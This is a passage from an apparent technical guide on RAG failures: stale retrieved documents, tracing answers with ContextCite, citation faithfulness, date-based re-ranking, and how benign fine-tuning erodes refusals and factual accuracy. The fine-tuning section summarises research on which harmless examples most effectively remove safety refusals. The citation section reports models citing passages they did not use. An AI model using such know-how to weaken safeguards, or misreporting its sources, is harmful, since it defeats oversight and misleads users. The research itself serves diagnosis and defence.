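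They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7. The swap moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen-72B and 7.82 in Llama-70B. The smaller shift multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. The reverse swap moved the preference in the opposite direction. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by no more than 0.04 logits.

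These headline figures come from the first layer, where the state at that position contains little beyond the date itself, so, as expected, the swap had almost the same effect as changing the date in the prompt. The later layers are more informative. In Llama-70B, 75% of the effect had reached the final position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, by layer 39 of 80. In Qwen-72B, 80% had reached it by layer 63 of 80. Most of the early contribution came from the attention layers, and some of the same attention components also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number passed a threshold. The large models seem to use a general ability to compare things when they handle a stated boundary.

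The swaps used only 20 questions per model, all of which the model already answered correctly at both dates. They help explain how a model chooses correctly between two options, but they explain less about why an outdated document makes a correct free-text answer wrong. Attempts to reverse such errors by changing the model's internals mostly failed. In Qwen-7B, the researchers added a pattern of numbers associated with current answers. At best this corrected 2 of 14 medical answers, no better than random patterns did.

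### When old and current passages arrive together

A search often returns the old page and its replacement together. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this case on a much larger scale. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a program to mark every changed sentence. They then used simple rules and a small trained model to remove changes that affected only the wording. For each remaining change, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a question with an old and a new answer. One question asks who is Master of the Horse, an office in the British royal household that passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde between two snapshots. The dataset has 96,124 questions, and the experiments used 10,000 of them.

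A correct answer scores +1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The total is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the table below, a distractor is a passage on a similar subject that doesn't contain the answer.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, two distractors | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
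| Current, old, one distractor | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| Old, two distractors | −67.1 | −64.9 | −60.7 |
| None | −19.2 | −11.0 | −1.5 |

Replacing one distractor with the old passage lowered the three models' scores by 22, 36 and 39 points, even though the current passage was still there. In a smaller check on 1,000 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell 25 points, from 88.4 to 63.3.

The paper's summary reports a loss of 20% or more. That fits these results, for which the passages were in order of relevance, but it doesn't hold for every order. With the newest passages first, Llama-70B lost only 9 points, while Qwen-7B's score fell to 6.7. Qwen-7B did much better with the oldest first, scoring 52.2. A developer can't assume that an order that suits one model will suit another.

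The prompt gave the current date and each document's last modification date, and told the model to use the most up-to-date information. The dates were enough here because the model only had to prefer the newer of two conflicting passages. In Ahmed and colleagues' test with dates alone, the model had no newer passage to compare.

Old passages alone scored far below no passages at all. Without documents, Llama-70B said it was unsure on 62% of questions and was wrong on 29%. With an old passage and two distractors, it was unsure on 5% and wrong on 81%. The old passage mostly replaced admissions of uncertainty with confident errors, rather than turning correct answers wrong. The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Llama-70B answered 14% of questions correctly with the old passage and 9% without documents, so a plain count of correct answers would have ranked the old passage higher.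 The penalty makes sense for drug doses, because a pharmacist who gets no answer can look the dose up.

All the models in HoH date from 2024 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the scores are not reliable estimates for a current system. GPT-5.5's medical results suggest that newer models can still have the problem, but that test did not include a current page alongside the stale one. HoH's old passages came from earlier versions of the same articles and closely resembled the current text. Stale documents in a company's index may be easier to tell apart from current ones, or may come from a different publisher and contradict the current page less directly.

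How often a search returns both old and current versions of a document depends on how it ranks results. With no weighting by date, HoH's search engine returned an old version among its top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Favouring recent pages reduced these figures to 50% and 70%, so it lost some current documents as well.

### From a flip rate to failures in use

The 66% flip rate comes from a benchmark of 317 reversals, in which every question has an answer that changed. Most questions put to a working assistant have answers that have not changed, so the rate does not measure the share of an application's answers that are wrong. Each test document was also very short, usually a heading, a year and the recommendation. A full guideline contains conditions and explanations that might make a model more cautious or more trusting, and other retrieved passages might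 contradict it.

The measurements also contain some error because a language model judged the answers. It agreed with the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers, but on only 42 of 50 in platform policy.

To estimate failures in use, a developer needs two further numbers:

share of answers made wrong = share of questions that bring back only a stale document × share of those the model would otherwise answer correctly × flip rate

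If 2% of the pharmacy's questions retrieve only withdrawn guidance, the model would answer 90% of those correctly without it, and the guidance turns 66% of those correct answers wrong, then outdated documents make about 1.2% of all answers wrong. The pharmacy can get the first number from its logs and the other two by replaying a sample of those questions with and without the documents.

The same quantities show when retrieval does more harm than good on questions where the advice has changed. Let a be the model's accuracy without documents, f the flip rate and s the share of these questions for which the document is stale. Suppose that a current document always produces a correct answer. Retrieval then corrects (1 − a)(1 − s) of the answers and spoils a × f × s. The two are equal when

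s = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + a × f)

For a model with 64% accuracy and a 66% flip rate, close to Llama-8B's medical results, retrieval helps until about 46% of the documents are stale. For a model with 95% accuracy and an 89% flip rate, close to GPT-5.5's, it helps only until about 6% are stale. A better model makes fewer mistakes that current documents can correct and gives more correct answers that stale ones can overturn. If a firm upgrades its model without removing stale documents from its index, retrieval could therefore start causing more errors than it corrects on these questions.

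### Outdated answers about voting

Election rules change often, which makes them a useful test of products in everyday use. On the eve of the November 2026 US midterm elections, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster NPR, found that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The report's figures came from a study of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* by the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026). Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

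The cause of these errors is not known. The 13.9% includes both outdated answers and other mistakes, and the published findings do not trace either kind to a source. In one case, Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). An old web page, old training data or a misreading of a current page could have caused that error. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison had found similar answers on the web version. Neither statement explains where the wrong dates came from.

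A second study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), did count outdated answers separately. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models with web search enabled questions about ten states. About 6% of the English answers were outdated and another 6% were wrong in other ways. The researchers chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, and asked each question once, so these rates are not typical of the whole country.

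Some of the outdated answers closely resemble failure A. All six models told Pennsylvania voters, in English or Spanish, that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Five of the six told Arizona voters they had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature. That had been the rule for elections with a federal office on the ballot, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 elections. A temporary rule has an end date as well as a start date, so a system that always prefers the newest document could go wrong again when the law lapses.

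In Arizona the models scored fairly close together, which de la Fuente and colleagues interpret as a sign that current information was hard to find online. This is plausible, but models with similar training data could also have learned the same outdated information. Answers without citations were much worse than the rest, and only a third of them were complete, probably because the model had not searched. If one of those answers gave an old rule, the rule must have come from training, and correcting a web page would not directly fix it. Replaying a question without the pages the model had read would show whether an old rule came from those pages or from training.

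## Tracing a wrong answer to a document and repairing the index

Replaying a failure without any documents can show that retrieval contributed to it, but not which document was at fault or how that document reached the prompt. In failure A, the pharmacy chain has to trace both the withdrawn guidance and the replacement that should have reached the model instead through the pipeline.

### Following both pages through the pipeline

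| Step | Question to ask | Where to look | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | Did the model write this answer, or did the system reuse an old one? | Cache log, with the age of each stored answer | The system returned an answer from before the guidance changed |
| Collect | Is the current page in the collection? | File list with versions and dates | Nobody collected it |
| Update | Is the old page gone? | Deletion log, and a search of the index for the old figure | The import program added the new page and kept the old one |
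| Split | Does each passage include the conditions that limit it? | The stored passages | A rule and its exception are in different passages |
| Rank | Which page ranks higher for this question? | Scores and positions, before and after any reordering | The old page ranks higher |
| Insert | Which passages did the model receive? | The full prompt | The current passage did not fit, or a summary left it out |
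| Answer | Did the model use the current passage? | The prompt beside the reply | The model ignored it |

Checking the cache first saves time. If the system reused a stored answer, the model did not run and the current index did not affect the reply, so the old dose can keep appearing after someone has corrected the index.

Suppose the chain rules out the cache and finds both pages in the collection. The publisher had put the new guidance at a new web address, and the import program added it as a separate document. The old page's withdrawal notice and dose table ended up in different passages. For the pharmacist's question, two passages from the old page ranked first and second, and the new dose table ranked seventh. The system puts only the top five passages in the prompt, so the model never received the new dose.

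Deleting the old page would move the new dose table up to fifth place, just high enough to be among the five passages the chain inserts. If it had ranked eighth, deletion would have removed the wrong dose without supplying the right one. The chain could insert ten passages, but these might include other old text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that better retrieval did not always produce better answers, possibly because extra passages make the right one harder to use. After deleting a page, the chain should also search the index for the old figure, because passages made from a deleted file can remain there.

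Published rules for assigning such errors to a stage don't fully cover this case. *FAIR-RAG* uses a diagnostic prompt to find the earliest error in the pipeline, which here is the import program's. Fixing only that error would leave the splitting fault, which could cause other wrong answers. Leung and colleagues attribute an error to the reordering step if it dropped any passage containing the correct answer, and to the language model if more than half of those passages reached it. If both versions of the page had reached the prompt, the error would be attributed to the model under their rule, although deleting the old page would be a simpler repair.

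Some systems summarise the retrieved passages to shorten the prompt, which makes an error harder to trace. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a summariser that reduced the text to about 8% of its length. An automatic checker accepted 86% of the model's citations when it compared them with the summaries, but only 12% when it used the original text. The same checker matched the summaries to their sources, with no human check, so the 12% is uncertain. Developers who use summaries should also log the original passages.

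### Scoring each passage by removing it

When several passages reached the prompt, passage attribution estimates how much each one contributed to a statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. Remove passages from the prompt at random, giving each a 50% chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would produce the original statement from the shortened prompt.
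3. Convert p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
4. Repeat a few dozen times, then fit

logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … 

where v is 1 if a passage was present and 0 if it was not. Each passage's weight w is its score. A positive weight means that the passage made the statement more likely. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, because a few sources usually account for most of the effect. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

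Suppose the prompt in failure A contained four passages. The withdrawn page and an old staff newsletter both give a maximum of eight tablets, the current page gives six, and a leaflet covers storage. The table shows made-up probabilities that the model answers "eight" for eight combinations of these passages. To keep the arithmetic simple, the combinations are chosen rather than random, and each passage appears in four of them.

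| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "eight" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | −2 |
| Withdrawn, current | 73% | 1 |
| Withdrawn, newsletter | 95% | 3 |
| Withdrawn, leaflet | 88% | 2 |
| Current, newsletter | 73% | 1 |
| Current, leaflet | 5% | −3 |
| Newsletter, leaflet | 88% | 2 |
| All four | 88% | 2 |

With a balanced set like this and no LASSO, a passage's weight is the average logit with the passage minus the average without it. The withdrawn page's weight is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5. The newsletter also has a weight of 2.5, the current page −1 and the leaflet 0.

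Removing one passage at a time would have been misleading. Removing only the withdrawn page lowers the probability of "eight" from 88% to just 73%, because the newsletter still contains the old dose. Removing only the newsletter has the same effect. Removing both lowers the probability to 5%, so the chain needs to delete or correct both.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small models on question answering and summarisation. With 32 removals, it matched or beat several alternatives, including removing one source at a time. When they planted malicious instructions in the prompt, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The method needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which some hosted models do not provide.

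The repeated passes also take time. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal, for example by using a smaller model to discard unimportant passages before the main model scores the rest. Another approach reads the scores from the model's attention layers in a single pass. In long conversations with AI agents, *Tokengeist* (2026) found that attention-based methods located the responsible text better than ContextCite, which took 64 passes. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention worked nearly as well as their method on one model and poorly on the other. A developer should therefore test an attention-based method on the model in use, perhaps by planting a false figure in a known passage.

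### Why a citation does not prove the cause

Many applications have the model cite its sources, so a developer tracing a wrong answer is likely to open the cited page first. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped produce the statement. A model may instead answer from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation.

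To look for post-rationalised citations, the researchers took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, and added them to other documents. The model cited an altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper treats these as post-rationalised citations, but the model may have used the altered documents, since they did contain the phrase.

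In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test. They replaced a value, usually a year, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original value had answered from memory. In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The cited passages could not have supported these claims, because the researchers had removed the original value from all of them.

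These rates depend on the false value chosen. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Models seem more likely to fall back on memory when a document looks implausible. About a quarter of the largest model's answers gave the passage's value but included an objection that the source seemed wrong.

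The pharmacy chain can use the same test by changing "eight" to "seven" in the withdrawn page and the newsletter, including their titles, and running the saved request again. If the assistant still answers "eight", the old dose probably comes from training. Changing the titles matters because leaving them unchanged roughly doubled the rates that Abbas and colleagues first measured. Using a different false number in each document might also show which document the model followed, although they did not test that.

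ContextCite cannot replace this test because, on Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better than chance at distinguishing claims drawn from the model's memory from those drawn from the passages. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer at once, and that the effect is small whenever memory or another passage can supply the same value.

The usual automatic check, in which a separate model judges whether a passage supports a claim, also did no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gave higher support scores to the claims from memory, though none of the cited passages contained the claimed value. This suggests that the checker missed altered numbers. A better checker would detect them, but if the documents were unaltered, it would still accept a claim from memory that happened to match the cited page.

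*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such citations. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. The internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model, at least for short factual questions.

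Many citations in search products are incorrect. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared 761,495 citations from ten models with the cited pages and judged that 30.6% misrepresented the page. The rate varied by model from 12.3% to 44.9%. The comparison tests whether a page supports a claim, so it does not show how many of the other 69.4% were faithful, meaning that the model actually used the page to produce the claim.

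### Comparing the repairs

Deleting the old version is the simplest repair and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It works only if the developer finds every copy, and it leaves the assistant unable to answer questions about the past. Moving old versions to a separate archive avoids the second problem.

Ranking by date leaves the old page in the index but makes it less likely to reach the model. Using a better search model does not have this effect by itself. In the HoH tests, Ouyang and colleagues found that the stronger of two embedding models retrieved the current passage for more questions (73% versus 70%), but also retrieved the outdated one for more questions (55% versus 53%).

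Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four documents closest in meaning to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains wording about replacing earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose an index covers 2004 to 2024, and a withdrawn page from 2019 has a similarity of 0.82 while its 2024 replacement has 0.74. The old page scores 0.41 + 0.375 = 0.785 and the new one 0.37 + 0.5 = 0.87, so the new page ranks higher. These scores leave out the 0.1 bonus. If it is added, a notice such as "this page has been superseded" should not trigger it for the old page.

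The test index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table gives the share of answers counted as poisoned before and after re-ranking.

| Field and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% → 54% | 67% → 66% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% → 61% | 75% → 71% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

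Re-ranking lowered the rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points when dates were correct, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. None of the changes was significant when dates were missing, and the re-ranker never selected the current document when dates were wrong. The percentages appear to count every question, including those the model would have got wrong without documents, so they are not strictly flip rates.

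Even with correct dates, more than half the answers were still poisoned. One likely reason is that, in an index covering 20 years, the formula gives a page only 0.025 points for being one year newer, which a small difference in similarity can outweigh. Wrong dates are also easy to introduce. If a file transfer had stamped the 2019 page with the year 2024, the page's score would have risen to 0.91, higher than its replacement's.

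A more precise repair is to record when each document's advice starts and stops applying, and which document replaces it. For a question about date t, the search then returns only documents for which

start date ≤ t < end date

A developer can instead put the end date in the prompt and let the model decide. Small models often failed to use a stated end date in Ahmed and colleagues' fixed-document test, but software can compare the dates reliably with any model. If someone enters the wrong end date, however, a filter hides a valid document without warning. A note in the prompt keeps the text and the date where a person can check them.

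For the pharmacy, it seems best to filter dosing guidance by these dates and show them in the prompt. Many publishers don't provide the dates, so someone has to find them. The import program could at least flag a new page that closely resembles an old one, so that a pharmacist can decide whether the new page replaces the old one.

### When the newest document is the wrong one

Scoring by recency can rank an old rule that still applies below a newer but less relevant page. In the example index, a page from 2004 gets a recency score of 0, so even with a similarity to the question of 0.90, its total is only 0.45. A 2024 page with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.75 and ranks above it, even if it concerns a different drug. The re-ranker scores only the four closest matches, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

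New guidance may also not have taken effect yet. If a publisher releases a lower dose limit in November that applies from January, the older page is correct until then. A newer page may cover only some patients, such as children, and leave the general rule unchanged. End dates don't handle that case, so the index also needs to record which patients each document covers.

When a question is about a past event, the date t in the filter should be the date of the event, not the date of the question. For example, if an inspector asks whether a prescription from March 2021 was within the limit, the assistant needs the guidance that applied in March 2021. A system that always uses today's date could give the inspector the wrong rule even if the index is perfectly maintained.

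### Saved readings of old text

Some systems save the model's internal state after it reads a long document, so that it doesn't have to process the document again for every question. Correcting the document does not change this saved state, so the developer has to rebuild it or supply the correction alongside it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) tests both options, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

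In the correction test, a long text contained one outdated fact, and a single sentence corrected it. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time. This rate was almost the same whether the model reread the old text or used its saved state. When 511 updates about other facts accompanied the correction, the rate fell to 9%. Selecting only the most relevant updates raised it to 24%. The test included only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the old one, so these figures are not general accuracy rates.

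The wording of the correction mattered much more. When the correction named the question it answered, the model used it more than 90% of the time, compared with 44% when it stated only the new fact. The model also adopted false values 88% of the time when the correction named the question, so a pharmacy that adds corrections in this form needs to control who can write them.

Rebuilding an ordinary saved state takes one pass through the new text. Some systems use a smaller, trained version called a cartridge, which takes more compute to rebuild. Shepard updated one as 13 new patient records arrived. Training only on each new record used about one-fifteenth as much compute as starting again, but after 13 updates accuracy was 37.5%, barely above the 35.0% of a cartridge that had not been updated. Mixing in half of the training material from earlier records raised accuracy to 51.8% and used about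 half as much compute as starting again. Shepard recommends rebuilding whenever the facts change and using corrections only until the rebuild is ready.

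## How fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens refusals and factual accuracy

In failure C, the assistant explains how to hide missing opioid tablets in the stock register, although the parent model refuses the same request. The chain might replay the request without its system prompt, still get the instructions, and find that they first appear at the fine-tuned checkpoint. A pharmacist might then read the advice-line replies used for training and find nothing harmful. Fine-tuning may still be the source, because harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse. Emergent misalignment is a different fault, in which bad examples from one narrow subject cause harmful behaviour across many.

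### How much harmless data can change a model

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

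| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Each dataset had its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training, so the prompt does not explain the rise. The categories where refusals weakened most included fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately remove a model's refusals at low cost by training it on a few harmful examples.

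Fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes does less damage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only a modest weakening from such datasets in their tests for *Safety Offset Learning*.

### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched Alpaca for the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones. They measured resemblance by comparing either gradients, the directions in which training on each example would move the weights, or the model's internal state at the end of each answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, which was 0% before fine-tuning.

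| The 100 training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random mathematics | 56.3% |
| Closest to harmful examples by gradient | 66.5% |
| Closest to harmful examples by internal state | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The examples chosen by internal state did slightly more damage than openly harmful ones. The top examples chosen by internal state were all lists, while those chosen by gradient also included mathematics and unit conversions. On Dolly, choosing by gradient worked better than choosing by internal state (53.3% against 31.8%).

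The same Alpaca examples also weakened newer models, though the gap between selected and random examples was smaller. Llama-3-8B reached 57.0% with the examples chosen by internal state and 25.9% with random ones. This is a problem for the pharmacy chain because its advice-line replies probably contain many numbered steps and dose calculations, which a reviewer looking for harmful content would have no reason to remove.

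### Refusals that depend on the first words

Because each token depends on those before it, a reply that begins "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that begins "1." will probably give steps. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), standard safety training acts mainly on these opening tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary data could undo safety training quickly, because the training answers rarely begin with an apology and each update makes such an opening slightly less likely.

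Fine-tuning that slightly changes how a model opens its responses can greatly reduce refusals, especially when a request is less obviously harmful. Suppose the parent model begins with a refusal 99% of the time for one harmful request and 90% for a less obvious one. If fine-tuning lowers the logit of a refusal by 3 in both cases, the rates fall to 83% and 31%. A harmful request about correcting a stock register may be of the less obvious kind, since staff have honest reasons to ask similar questions.

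The list experiment supports this explanation. When He et al. rewrote the answers as lists, sometimes just by putting "1." at the front, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary examples, and then made every reply start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. Many replies in the second version apologised and then complied, so the opening of a reply does not fully explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals.

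Safety training can also affect later parts of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference training done in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### Forgetting

In catastrophic forgetting, training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier. Qi and colleagues suggested this as one possible cause of the damage. To test the idea, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B. Fine-tuning that model on its own answers did far less damage than fine-tuning it on the originals. Fine-tuning therefore does little harm by itself, and most of the damage comes from something unfamiliar in the original answers. This could be their content, as the forgetting explanation requires, or just their style and opening words.

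Guo and colleagues found signs of forgetting when they used more data. Full fine-tuning of the standard Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% and lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. With 5,000 examples, the attack success rate was 71.2% and the MMLU score was 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would probably notice such a large loss of knowledge and choose gentler training settings.

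The model still seems to recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning. After training on 100 examples, signs of refusal still built up through its layers, but signs of compliance appeared earlier and grew stronger. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly disturbs the last layers, which determine whether a recognised harmful request leads to a refusal. As evidence, they report that copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the final layer's state almost directly determines the next word.

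Refusals also came back easily, which is better evidence. After the 100-example run, training on just 10 examples of refusals returned the attack success rate to 0%, and after the 5,000-example run, 50 were enough. So few examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also concludes that general forgetting is not a sufficient explanation, although its measurements come from fine-tuning on harmful examples.

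### Overlap with harmful training

The gradient comparison rests on a formula. If g is the gradient of the loss on an example and η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), then one step of training on a harmless example changes the loss on a harmful one by about

−η × (g of the harmless example · g of the harmful example)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the loss on the harmful example falls. The model becomes more likely to write the harmful answer without having been trained on it. He and colleagues measured an average similarity to harmful examples of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school mathematics problems and −0.04 for random examples, on a scale from −1 to 1. These differences are small, and they match the order of damage only roughly, since mathematics did more harm than lists.

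When He and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples only by similarity to harmful answers, training on the 100 least similar led to a higher attack success rate (53.1%) than training on the 100 most similar (46.6%). They corrected the ranking by subtracting each example's similarity to refusals of the same requests. The attack success rate was then 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100.

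Guo and colleagues concluded that overlap affects how bad the damage is but isn't necessary for it. In their test on Llama-3.1-8B, the 100 examples with the least overlap still produced an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random ones. However, they describe ranking examples only by similarity to harmful ones, a method He and colleagues had found unreliable, so the test may understate how much overlap matters. The formula also describes only one small step of training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead tracks how the weights drift in unsafe directions over all of training.

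### The prompt template

A prompt template is the fixed text placed around a user's words, including the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics problems with several templates, then tested it on 400 harmful requests. The safety prompt in the table is Meta's standard instruction to be helpful while staying safe.

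| Template in training | Template in use | Attack success rate | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Chat markers | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Chat markers and safety prompt | 0% | 6.5% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | Chat markers and safety prompt | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers and safety prompt | 1.1% | 30.0% |
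| Alpaca's template, no chat markers | Alpaca's template, no chat markers | 57.5% | 34.0% |

Developers usually train a model with the same prompt template they will use later. Here, including the safety prompt in training made the model less safe than leaving it out altogether, probably because the model learned to answer whenever that text appeared. Adding the safety prompt only after training kept the attack success rate at 1.1% but lowered the mathematics score by about three points.

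A developer should, however, keep the chat markers throughout. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state at the markers that open its turn separates harmful requests from harmless ones much more clearly than its state at the words it writes. This may be why refusals weakened so much without the markers.

The pharmacy chain should check which system prompt its training examples contained. If every example included the safety instructions the assistant now uses, the training may have taught the model to answer despite them.

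### Differences between languages, models and training runs

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English, translated them into eight other languages, and used them to fine-tune small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. They tested 357 models with 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English barely changed its answers to harmful requests in English. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, but non-English training generally made it refuse more often in English. A company that tested only in English could have concluded that its Portuguese assistant had become safer.

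Some models complied less after tuning, which doesn't always mean they became safer. After fine-tuning in Hindi, Qwen3-0.6B complied with 37% of harmful English requests, down from 83%, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it may simply have become worse at answering. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally changed less.

Chance also affects the result. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly five times with the same settings, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, one of the resulting models complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. A researcher who compared two learning rates with one run each might mistake a nine-point gap like this for an effect of the learning rate.

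### When new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model get facts wrong that it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts, taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to group the facts by how well the model knew them, then fine-tuned separate copies on facts from each group.

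The first figure in each pair in the table comes from when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. The second comes from after 50 epochs, when the model had learned every training example. The last column covers test facts for which the untuned model's most likely answer was always correct.

| Facts used for training | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on the best-known facts |
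|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model had not learned wrong answers to them. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer questions without knowing the answers. Training on facts of one kind that the model did not know, such as locations, also lowered its accuracy on other kinds, such as founders.

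In mixed datasets, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the damage came as it learned them. The researchers summarised this with a fitted equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

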